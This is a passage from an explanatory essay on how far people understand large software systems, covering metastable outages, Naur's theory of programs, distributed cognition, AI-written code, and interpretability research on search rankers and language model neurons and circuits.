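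They limit this claim to what they call coalitions, in which different organisations own the systems and can change them without asking each other. They contrast this inherent complexity with epistemic complexity, where the relationships are stable enough to understand in principle but too numerous for people to know. They consider software engineering very effective where one organisation controls everything and inherent complexity is fairly low. A search engine is a mixed case because one company controls its programs, but website owners change their pages in response to the ranking, as the content farms did.

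Their more general claim that nobody can predict the properties of a complex system by analysing its parts seems too strong. In the retry example, the server's speed, the queue limit, the timeout and the load are enough to show that the service can get stuck. The model that Isaacs and colleagues built also shows roughly where the danger begins, at a queue of about 40 with 30 more requests waiting for a retry. Engineers had access to all these numbers before anyone built such models, but they hadn't thought to consider them together.

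The post-mortems are also evidence that these interactions can be understood. Amazon's and Cloudflare's engineers explained their failures step by step from what the components did, as a mechanistic explanation requires. This evidence is somewhat selective, because companies are more likely to publish a detailed account of a failure once they have solved it. Huang and colleagues also reproduced several types of metastable failure in small applications of their own, which is a stricter test of understanding than giving a convincing account.

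But explaining a failure is much easier than predicting it. Engineers who investigate an outage know how it ended and can work backwards along one path. To predict one, they would have to consider every path that might matter. Meta's 18,500 services form 171 million pairs and about a trillion groups of three. Most of these combinations never interact, but the counts leave out interactions between copies of the same program, like the one that caused the DynamoDB outage. In 2021 Bronson and colleagues surveyed the ways engineers had found to protect systems against known metastable failures, all of them devised after the fact. They considered protection against unknown ones an open problem.

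Isaacs and colleagues have since made progress with a mathematical model that takes seconds to analyse. They use it to choose which settings to test in slower, more realistic simulations. But when they ran their one-server example on Amazon's real infrastructure, the share of retries after the surge was 20 percent higher than in the simulation, and they hadn't yet found out why. The largest system they had simulated contained three services. They presented this work in May 2025, aiming to rule out metastable failures throughout AWS. The EC2 management program collapsed that October, and Amazon has since promised tests of how it recovers.

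Engineers can sometimes prevent a failure without predicting what will cause it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the gaming platform's server manager and proved that it would settle after any disturbance of a specified kind. The proof didn't depend on knowing where the original fault was. Similarly, the shorter queue in the retry example works without anyone foreseeing the next surge, because a full queue of 35 requests clears in 3.5 seconds and clients wait for 5. But that protection depends on the server handling 10 requests a second. If a hardware fault halved its speed, a full queue would take 7 seconds to clear, and the retries would start again.

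## Understanding divided among many people and AI tools

Hyung-Jin Kim worked on parts of Google Search as different as Navboost and Tangram. But according to U.S. Department of Justice notes on his February 2025 call, he knew little about the details of eDeepRank, a system meant to make signals from language models more transparent. A separate team had worked on the Knowledge Graph, Google's store of facts about people, places and things. If someone searches for the height of Barack Obama's wife, the Knowledge Graph gives the ordinary search programs her name.

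Kim could explain what the Knowledge Graph contributes without having built it, and he could presumably have learned about eDeepRank by asking the engineers who ran it. Engineers worked on the topicality signal alone almost constantly until about 2020, and nobody could have followed every project of that size from the inside. If Google understands its search engine, it does so through people who each know a part and can ask each other about the rest.

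### Programs that outgrow their makers

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972) thought that large programs were already too hard to understand in this way. He contrasted Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, with the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Mathlab was based on explicit theories, so a user who rejected one of its results had to find a programming error or disagree with a piece of mathematics. The programmers of the targeting systems had combined various techniques until the systems worked. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left, and no single person or small team could understand its inner workings.

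Weizenbaum concluded that organisations were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that they could no longer change those rules because any substantial modification was likely to break the system. He quoted a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but worried that they might do so too slowly for their criticism to matter.

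Weizenbaum developed the argument in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage quoted by the blogger Natalie, he argues that people can program things they don't thoroughly understand, because programming is usually experimental. The University of St Andrews lecture slide *What computers shouldn't do* illustrates his view with the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. In Creel's terms, that person understands the algorithm but not the run.

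Weizenbaum's claim about individuals and small teams has held up well, but his claim that large systems can't change has not, at least for Google. People and automated tools made about 40,000 changes to Google's main repository on a typical workday in 2015. Most were probably small, but enough small changes can replace a large part of a system. Weizenbaum also left open whether a large team could understand a system that a small one couldn't.

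His student Rosenberg (1980) made the claim more precise in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, arguing that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, agreed that programs were hard to understand and called this a great shortcoming, but thought programmers could address it. He thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. Buchanan had worked on Dendral, a chemistry program that Weizenbaum praised. Google's debugging window provides part of what Buchanan asked for by showing engineers which signals put one page above another.

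### What leaves with the programmers

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important knowledge about a program was not in any document. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group of programmers who had written a compiler, a program that translates code in a programming language into machine instructions. A second group wanted to extend the compiler to a slightly larger language. They had the full code and long written discussions of the design, and they could ask the first group for advice.

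When the second group proposed ways to add the new features, several major proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation covered at length. These proposals were patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The first group noticed this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it useless.

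Naur's second case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any more documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, yet regularly ran into difficulties that the first group cleared up easily.

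Naur said the experienced programmers had a theory of the program, using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone with this theory can explain how the program relates to the world and why each part is the way it is, and can see how to change it when people need something new. In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, though it may keep producing useful results. He considered it "strictly impossible" to revive a program from its documentation alone, and usually preferred to let a new team solve the problem afresh.

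Suppose the three-page search program breaks ties by putting the lower-numbered page first, because its author numbered the pages from oldest to newest and wanted older pages to win. The code doesn't record this reason. A new programmer who renumbered the pages alphabetically would see no error message, but ties would no longer favor older pages.

The new programmer could still derive the result of every query, though. A mechanistic explanation can leave out why anyone chose the parts. The researchers who reconstructed the MOS 6502 from photographs simulated every transistor without needing to know the designers' reasons. When a program dies in Naur's sense, the information that determines what it does remains, but people lose the ability to change it well and may lose the quickest way to understand how it works.

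Naur's evidence also doesn't fully support his conclusion. He relied on his own experience and on what people had told him first-hand, and the second group's difficulties don't show that they couldn't have worked out the theory with more time. He conceded that reviving a theory might be possible but expensive, and that the revived theory might differ from the original.

### What a team can do that its members can't

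The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a team whose knowledge was divided among its members from the start. *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how sailors on a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Sailors on each side sighted landmarks and reported their bearings. Another wrote the bearings down, and a plotter drew each one as a line on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. The sailors who took the bearings didn't need to know the ship's position, and the plotter didn't need to see the landmarks.

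Hutchins used the term "distributed cognition" to describe how a ship's navigation team, with its instruments and charts, carried out a calculation that no member did alone. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, each bearing required extra arithmetic. After many attempts, the sailors settled into an efficient way of dividing this work that none of them had planned.

So a group can do something well before any member can describe how the group does it. Hutchins's account is therefore better evidence about how well groups perform than about whether they can explain what they do. A search company can return good results billions of times a day without being able to derive them. The sailors also had a check on their work that few software engineers have, because everything came together on one chart, where the three lines would usually fail to meet if somebody misread a bearing.

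Logicians define group knowledge more strictly. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from what its members know between them, even if no member knows it. In the earlier example of the rearranged index, the index team knew about the new order, and the sorter's programmers knew that the sorter kept tied pages in index order. Together these facts imply that pages 1 and 3 would change places, but neither team could have inferred this alone.

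The main objection to the idea that a company can understand a system of any size by hiring enough people is that most pairs of services would have no engineer who understood both. If one engineer can thoroughly understand five services, 3,700 engineers could cover all 18,500 of Meta's services. But five services make only ten pairs, so together the engineers would know both services in at most 37,000 pairs, about one in 4,600 of all the possible pairs. For every pair to have an engineer who knew both services, Meta would need at least 17 million engineers.

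Modules make the problem much smaller. If each service calls five others, there are at most 92,500 direct connections, or 25 for each of the 3,700 engineers to study, which seems manageable. But this count leaves out connections that nobody has identified, such as those between two services that compete for the same machine, and managers can't assign engineers to study those.

### Overrating one's own understanding

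Dividing the work in this way also depends on engineers knowing where their own knowledge ends, which people are often bad at. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments on this that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
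3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, with a causal chain connecting the steps.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower once they had tried to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

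One likely cause is that "how does this work?" can mean either "how do I operate this?" or "how do its parts produce its behaviour?" *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse these two kinds of knowledge. Software engineers could easily make this mistake, because modules are meant to let them use a service without knowing how it works inside. An engineer who has successfully called a service for years may feel familiar with a mechanism they have never seen.

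*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing can also expose the illusion of understanding about something unrelated. Part of the drop in ratings may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than a gap in the particular explanation. Engineers also regularly find out what happens when an explanation is wrong, unlike most people who own a zipper.

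### How incidents correct engineers' pictures of a system

In March 2017 about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents in which software had surprised the engineers who ran it. Their report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, is named after the storm that stranded some of them there. It opens with "Woods' theorem", the claim that any one person's picture of a system rapidly becomes less accurate as the system gets more complex. This is a generalisation from experience and, unlike Turing's result, has no mathematical proof.

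The report explains that engineers never see a running program directly. They see screens, type commands, and use a mental model of the system to infer what is happening. Each engineer's model differs a little from everyone else's, and all the models go out of date as the system changes.

In one of the three incidents, engineers wanted to set up a single test server:

1. The setup failed because a new application didn't work with the stored version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages.
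2. Someone changed the setup instructions to install the newest version.
3. An automatic updater that ran every ten minutes found the new instructions and began to apply them to several hundred working servers.
4. The new version failed to start, so the site lost more and more servers. The engineers also lost monitoring tools that depended on Apache.

The site survived because the updater was broken on a few machines, which kept running the old version. The engineers had believed that installing one server couldn't affect the rest. Restarting Apache worked, though they needed several hours to deal with all the effects.

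In another incident, a server became so slow that even simple commands took minutes. The company recorded every command its engineers typed, partly to review incidents afterwards. A program that processed log messages had got stuck, so messages backed up and each new command had to wait while the recorder tried to write to the log. The engineers did not consider a cause further along the logging process until late in their investigation. Stopping the stuck program solved the problem.

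The vulnerabilities behind the three incidents had existed for weeks or months, and the engineers commonly said they hadn't known the system worked that way. Yet they quickly formed and abandoned hypotheses, revising their models as they went. One or two people usually started, and others joined because somebody called them or they noticed the trouble. An incident can thus bring together facts that different people had known separately. Allspaw (2018), in *Taking Human Performance Seriously In Software*, lists "re-calibration" through post-incident reviews among the report's themes.

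Companies chose the three incidents themselves, and engineers had managed to block or limit the worst effects of each, so the incidents can't show how often this succeeds. Incidents are also a slow way to correct a mental model, since an engineer can be wrong about a component for years if it never fails. SNAFUcatchers estimate that without engineers' continuous efforts, many internet platforms would stop working in days, most in weeks and all within a year. If so, Naur was too optimistic about how long a dead program can keep running.

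### Programs that AI agents write

By 2026 engineers could produce very large programs without reading all of the code. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer supervised the AI model Claude as it moved Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines, and reading them at one line per second would have taken thirteen and a half hours a day for all 11 days. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team.

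Rewrites are a favourable case because people already understand much of what the old program does and why, and they can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This can show that the new program behaves correctly on those inputs even if nobody has read it. If agents write a new program from a short description, there is no old version to compare it with, and possibly nobody has ever had its theory.

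Source code can be hard to understand even when it is written in a language that programmers can read. Juliano (2019), in *Towards Transparent Machine Learning*, proposed that AI systems should produce readable programs in place of neural networks, but warned that incomprehensible code would be "just another type of opaque model". His example included a function whose name was a string of 16 letters and digits. Current models choose much better names, but a reader still has the harder task of learning how hundreds of thousands of lines fit together.

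Naur would presumably have denied that an AI agent could have the theory of a program. He argued that changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that rules can't capture this kind of similarity, just as they can't capture the resemblance between two faces. But computers now recognise faces without anyone having written rules for it, so this argument no longer rules out machines. It would be better to test an agent on the abilities Naur listed: explaining how the program relates to the world, justifying its parts and fitting in changes. An agent that starts each task with only the code and some notes is in the position of Naur's second group, even if it wrote the code the day before.

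In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to supervise an AI. The assistant didn't make the programmers significantly faster on average.

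Participants who left the coding to the assistant learned little, while those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it had written, did much better. This was one short session with a chat assistant, so it is weak evidence about a senior engineer who spends months directing agents. But it does suggest that using an assistant needn't prevent understanding.

### Explanations and answers

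An engineer who inherits code that nobody has read can ask an AI model to explain it. *SWE-QA* (Peng et al., 2025) tested models on 576 questions about real software projects, some of which required following connections through several files. The models did best when they could search the project's files. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a test like this measures whether the model's answer is right, not what the person reading it understands.

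The philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines explaining something as giving an audience information that lets them reach a justified understanding of it, not just a feeling of understanding. What counts as sufficient understanding depends on the audience's abilities and goals. For example, someone who wants to build a copy of a Lego castle needs an explanation of how to put it together.

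The invented ranking formula from an earlier section put page A above page B. Imagine that an engineer asks an AI model why, and the model answers that page A's text matched the query better. The answer is correct, and it may be all a website owner wants to know. But the engineer still can't say what would happen if page B had twice as many links. If the model gives the formula and the values, the engineer can work that out without asking again.

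To tell understanding from access to answers, the engineer can put the model aside, write down what they expect the program to do in a new case, and then run the program. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, similarly recommends that scientists expose gaps in their understanding by turning their ideas into formal models and recording their plans in advance. He thinks their explanations will always be incomplete because the world is infinitely complex. His reason applies to the people who search and the websites they find, but a fixed version of the code is finite, and engineers can run it as often as they like.

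Without such a check, AI models could make the illusion of explanatory depth worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Engineers could similarly overestimate how well their company understands its own code if they assumed that they could always ask a model about code that none of them had studied.

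AI models could also help with the problem that the 3,700 engineers could not solve. An agent that read the code of both the index and the sorter might notice that the new table would change the order of tied pages. If checking a pair of services cost one cent, a company could check all 171 million pairs at Meta for $1.7 million. Checking every group of three would cost over $10 billion, so the agents would have to choose which groups to check. If the agents flagged 1 percent of the pairs and an engineer spent one minute on each warning, reading them all would take about 14 years of full-time work.

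## Ranking models that are learned from data

An engineer or AI agent can learn much less about a learned component by reading its code than about an ordinary program. The code of a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and it can be nearly the same for a network that ranks web pages and one that translates Danish. The two networks do different things because they have different weights, which are the numbers set during training.

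The weights of a very small network are easy to read. This invented one has two units and scores a page from two numbers, a and b:

- first unit = max(0, a − b)
- second unit = max(0, b − a)
- score = 5 − first unit − second unit

At most one unit is above zero at a time, and the units sum to the distance between a and b. If a is the year of a page and b is a year in the query, the network favours pages from the year in the query. For "election results 2020", a page from 2020 scores 5, one from 2023 scores 2 and one from 2016 scores 1. Someone who studied only the first unit would think the network penalised new pages. The three lines also don't show that a and b are years.

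A ranker from the MiniLM family, which is small by current standards, has about 33 million weights, stored in a file of about 130 megabytes. A program can record every activation, the number that a unit puts out, for any query and page. Listing this component's parts and recording its states is therefore easy, though doing so is very hard for the rest of a search engine. Working out what the network computes is the hard part. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see. Jonas and Kording had much the same problem after recording every transistor in a chip.

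### Queries and pages as points

RankEmbed is a dual encoder that adds a few pages to those Google finds through its index. One encoder turns the query into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another does the same for each page. A page's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's vector, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

Suppose someone searches the three-page web for "masala chai", which is spiced tea with milk. Neither word is in the index, so the small program from the first section would give every page 0 points. A dual encoder can still rank the pages. With invented two-number vectors, page 3 ("tea with milk") gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10 points and comes first.

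| | Vector | Score | Vector after rotation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: masala chai | (3, 2) | | (0.2, 3.6) | |
| Page 1: black coffee | (0, −1) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) | −2 |
| Page 2: green tea and black tea | (3, 0) | 9 | (1.8, 2.4) | 9 |
| Page 3: tea with milk | (2, 2) | 10 | (−0.4, 2.8) | 10 |

In the first set of vectors, the first number seems to stand for tea and the second for milk. Rotating all four points around the origin by about 53 degrees gives the second set. Every score stays the same, but each number now mixes tea and milk. Since both sets rank pages identically, good rankings are no reason to expect the readable set. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers.

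A dual encoder is fast because it can compute the vectors of all the pages before anyone types a query, but it has to summarise each page without knowing what the searcher will ask. According to U.S. Department of Justice notes from Pandu Nayak's January 2025 call, Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month of search data. Google also uses RankEmbed in FastSearch, a product that finds pages on which the Gemini app can base its answers.

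### DeepRank and the black box

DeepRank works on far fewer pages and does a harder task. At the 2023 trial in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government's lawyer showed Nayak a 2019 Google presentation that gave "Still a black box" and "various protections to limit model" as reasons for not turning ranking entirely over to deep learning. Nayak agreed that it would be risky for Google, or anyone else, to turn everything over to such a system, saying, "I think it makes it very hard to control."

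Engineers can sometimes control a model without understanding it. Suppose Google let DeepRank add between 0 and 3 points to a page's score. A page that led another by more than 3 points on the other signals would stay ahead, whatever the network computed. An engineer could prove this without examining its weights. Nayak didn't describe the actual protections. A limit like this works only if the network is one part of a larger formula.

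Nayak found it harder to say what DeepRank had learned. An internal newsletter claimed DeepRank could learn the language understanding and common sense that human raters rely on, but had far too little capacity for the "vast amount of world knowledge" behind users' preferences. Nayak suspected it had some world knowledge too. He was confident it had learned something about both, but "would be hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement". He said people could only infer such things.

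Any such statement might also go out of date. Google has to retrain RankBrain regularly to keep it current with new events, and each round of training changes the weights. An engineer who had worked out the role of a unit in one version would have to check whether it still played that role in the next.

Google has tried to split the scores of its language models into parts that resemble its older, hand-crafted signals. According to U.S. Department of Justice notes from a call with Hyung-Jin Kim, eDeepRank is one such attempt. Nayak said on his own call that Google had managed to decompose DeepRank's signals this way. Combining the network's predicted parts with the traditional signals also gave better results.

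How much this helps depends on what the named parts leave out. Suppose DeepRank gives page A 9 points and page B 7, and engineers can attribute 5 of A's points and all 7 of B's to the page's text and date. B scores higher on the named parts, so A ranks first only because of its 4 unexplained points. Even for B, which has no unexplained points, an engineer would know only that the network rated the text highly, and would still have to find out why. Neither set of notes gives the number of unexplained points for real pages.

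### A feed with few parts

X, formerly Twitter, has gone much further than Google in handing ranking to a neural network. In January 2026 it published code for the system that chooses posts for its For You feed, and it has since updated that code. Its engineers wrote that they had eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics. The system now relies mostly on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They based it on Grok, the language model made by X's sister company xAI.

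The system has four main components. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts that the user follows. Phoenix uses a dual encoder to find posts from other accounts, and a transformer to estimate how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, such as liking it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. Home Mixer assembles the feed, using a general framework called Candidate Pipeline.

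Suppose that a like counts 1 point, a reply 10 and a block −50.

| | Like | Reply | Block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 20% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.10 |

Post A ranks higher because the differences in likes and replies cancel out and users are less likely to block its author. This breakdown is as exact as the one for Google's signals. But the reason the chance of a block is 0.4 percent for post B is somewhere in the transformer's weights, and engineers have no named feature to look up.

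An outsider couldn't even get that far with the January release, because X left out the real values of the points. It also withheld the trained weights of the network that ranks the live feed and the data the network had learned from. People outside X could read how the program was organised, but they couldn't use it to work out what a particular user would see.

Several heuristics remained. The program removed duplicates, old posts, posts the user had already seen, and posts from accounts the user had blocked or muted. It lowered the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one person didn't fill the feed, and it adjusted the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Choosing how many points a reply is worth is also hand-crafting. The engineers' claim about features is therefore best read as applying only to how the system judges what interests a user.

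The ranker that Twitter described in 2023 used thousands of features, and the company published the points it gave each action. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Explaining why a post ranked highly could mean searching a long list of features, but each one had a definition, and an engineer could change it and see how the score changed. The newer transformer takes the user's recent activity as input and extracts patterns that engineers did not define. X's system therefore has fewer parts to list, but much of what the old features recorded is now in the transformer's weights, and nobody has labeled it.

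### A familiar formula inside a neural network

Sometimes researchers can recover names for what a ranking network has learned. Nayak said on the January 2025 call that Google's traditional approach was in the style of Okapi BM25, a formula that search engineers have used since the 1990s. A page's BM25 score is the sum, over the words in the query, of

rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length)).

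Here f is how often the word occurs on the page. A word's rarity, usually called its inverse document frequency or IDF, is higher if fewer pages contain it. One common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of pages and n is the number that contain the word. Engineers choose k, which controls how quickly repeating the word stops raising the score, and b, which controls how much the formula penalises long pages.

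The example query is "coffee tea" on the three-page web, with k = 1 and b = 0.5. "Coffee" is on one page and "tea" is on two, so their rarities are 0.98 and 0.47. The pages have 2, 5 and 3 words.

| | Simple count | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| Page 1: black coffee | 1 | 0.98 × 1.11 = 1.09 |
| Page 2: green tea and black tea | 2 | 0.47 × 1.23 = 0.58 |
| Page 3: tea with milk | 1 | 0.47 × 1.03 = 0.48 |

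Counting words puts page 2 first because it mentions tea twice. BM25 ranks page 1 first because it is short and contains the rarer word. Even if a page repeated "tea" a thousand times, the second factor would still be below 2.

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, looked for this formula in a network that nobody had designed around it. They studied a MiniLM cross-encoder, a ranker that reads the query and the page together. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, an attention head being a unit that passes information from some words to others. To find the heads that matter, they used a method called path patching:

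1. They ran the network on a short text, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada."
2. They ran it again with one change that should raise the score, such as another "Quebec" or the similar word "Toronto" at the end.
3. They copied the output of one head from the second run into the first, held the other parts fixed, and measured how much the score changed.
4. They then worked backwards to find which earlier heads supplied the important ones.

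The researchers identified four heads near the end of the network, two in the middle and thirteen that mostly come earlier. The thirteen match words in the query with the same or similar words on the page. As in BM25, they respond less to each further repetition of a word, and their response also depends on the page's length. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with an average, the mean score of the texts with an extra word such as "Quebec" fell from 5.1 to −4.4. The four final heads appear to add up the matches, giving rarer words more weight.

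The network stores the rarity of each word in the table of vectors it begins with. One component of this table correlated with rarity at −0.71. To test whether the network uses this component, Lu and colleagues changed it. When they made "computer" look rarer, a text that repeated that word generally scored higher for a query that contained it. When they changed the component too much, the effect partly reversed.

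They then built a simpler model from the parts they had found, combining the matching heads' activity with the rarity numbers. They fitted a separate version for each query length from 1 to 22 and tested the model on queries from 12 datasets.

| | Median correlation with the network's scores | Mean quality of the ranking, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 1 | 0.51 |
| Simpler model | 0.84 | 0.45 |
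| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Simpler model with random inputs | 0.00 | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.84 means the simpler model accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in the network's scores. If the scores followed bell curves, it and the network would agree on which page is better for about 82 percent of pairs, while BM25 and the network would agree on about 65 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to BM25 because the researchers fitted their own model directly to the network's scores.

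Lu and colleagues also report that their model reached 88.4 percent of the network's ranking quality. This is weaker evidence, because random inputs reached 69 percent and because two rankers can do equally well for different reasons. BM25 even beat the network while resembling it much less.

This is still one of the clearest accounts of how a learned ranker works, because the researchers changed parts of the network and observed the effects they had predicted. They didn't analyse the layers of neurons between the attention heads, and they suggest that some of the unexplained variation may come from those layers or from knowledge about the world that the network learned in training. Nayak had been unable to say precisely how much of that knowledge DeepRank had.

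### Circuits in language models

A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together do one job. Circuits are harder to find in language models than in a ranker that produces a single score, because language models do so many jobs.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method called circuit tracing. They trained a second network to replace a language model's neurons with a larger number of features, each meant to represent one concept. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features had influenced which. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The model answered Sacramento after they replaced the features for Texas with those for California.

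In a small model, the best replacement network predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Like Google's debugging window, it gives what Creel called run transparency, but doesn't show what the model would do with a different prompt.

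The second network may not be necessary. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate a model's activity into features, which gives a sparse description, one in which only a few parts matter at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons gave descriptions that were just as sparse, and they used this result to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

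OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model itself simpler. In November 2025 they described transformers that they had trained with nearly all the weights fixed at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. One of their tasks was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this is short enough to follow:

1. One neuron near the start responds to any quotation mark, and another shows whether it is single or double.
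2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The same head copies the second neuron's information to the end of the text, where the model needs to choose the closing mark.

To test a circuit, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other parts with averages and checked that the model could still do the task. They also removed the circuit and checked that the model failed. Circuits from the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability. But the researchers chose simple tasks, so the result doesn't show what share of the model's behaviour they could explain. Sparse models also need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, which is a serious drawback in a search engine that must answer in a fraction of a second.

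The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, has set a stricter standard for much smaller networks. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Some process a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The researchers more or less fully understood a network with 32 weights that does this for lists of three. They had made only partial progress on one with 432 weights that does it for lists of ten, although a programmer could do the same job in a few lines of code.

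ARC judges an explanation by whether people can use it to estimate how often the network is right without running it on examples. The estimate must be about as accurate as one made by running the network on random lists with the same amount of computing. Passing this test is much harder than finding a circuit that keeps working when everything else is switched off, so the results from AlgZoo and from OpenAI's sparse models don't contradict each other.

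ARC is interested in this standard because tests on examples miss rare failures. Suppose a ranking network puts a dangerous page first for one query in ten million. A random test set of 15,000 queries, the size Google often uses, would miss the failure 99.85 percent of the time. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) hopes researchers will be able to infer from the learned algorithm how often such failures occur, even if nobody has seen one.

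### What single neurons do

Researchers first hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

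In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to establish the earlier view. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. He also describes neurons in language models that grow like branches during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

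Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. He estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the last group would contain between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

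He calls this a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher who ignores the weak responses would say it has one job, while one who counts them might say it has several.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those groups for each piece raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 percent.

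AI agents then wrote short descriptions of single neurons, and another model used them to predict which passages would activate each neuron. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off that such a simulation could have repaired.

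An accuracy of 95 percent can be less useful than it sounds when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates the neuron strongly, and predictions are wrong 5 percent of the time both for those passages and for the rest. Among 100,000 passages, a model using the description would pick out 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron, along with 4,995 that don't. Real descriptions may do better than this on random text, and the simulation test doesn't have the same problem.

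The result about weak activations may also become less reassuring as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each piece of text to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone following the whole computation for one word would have more neurons to examine in the largest model, even though a larger part of the network was not needed.

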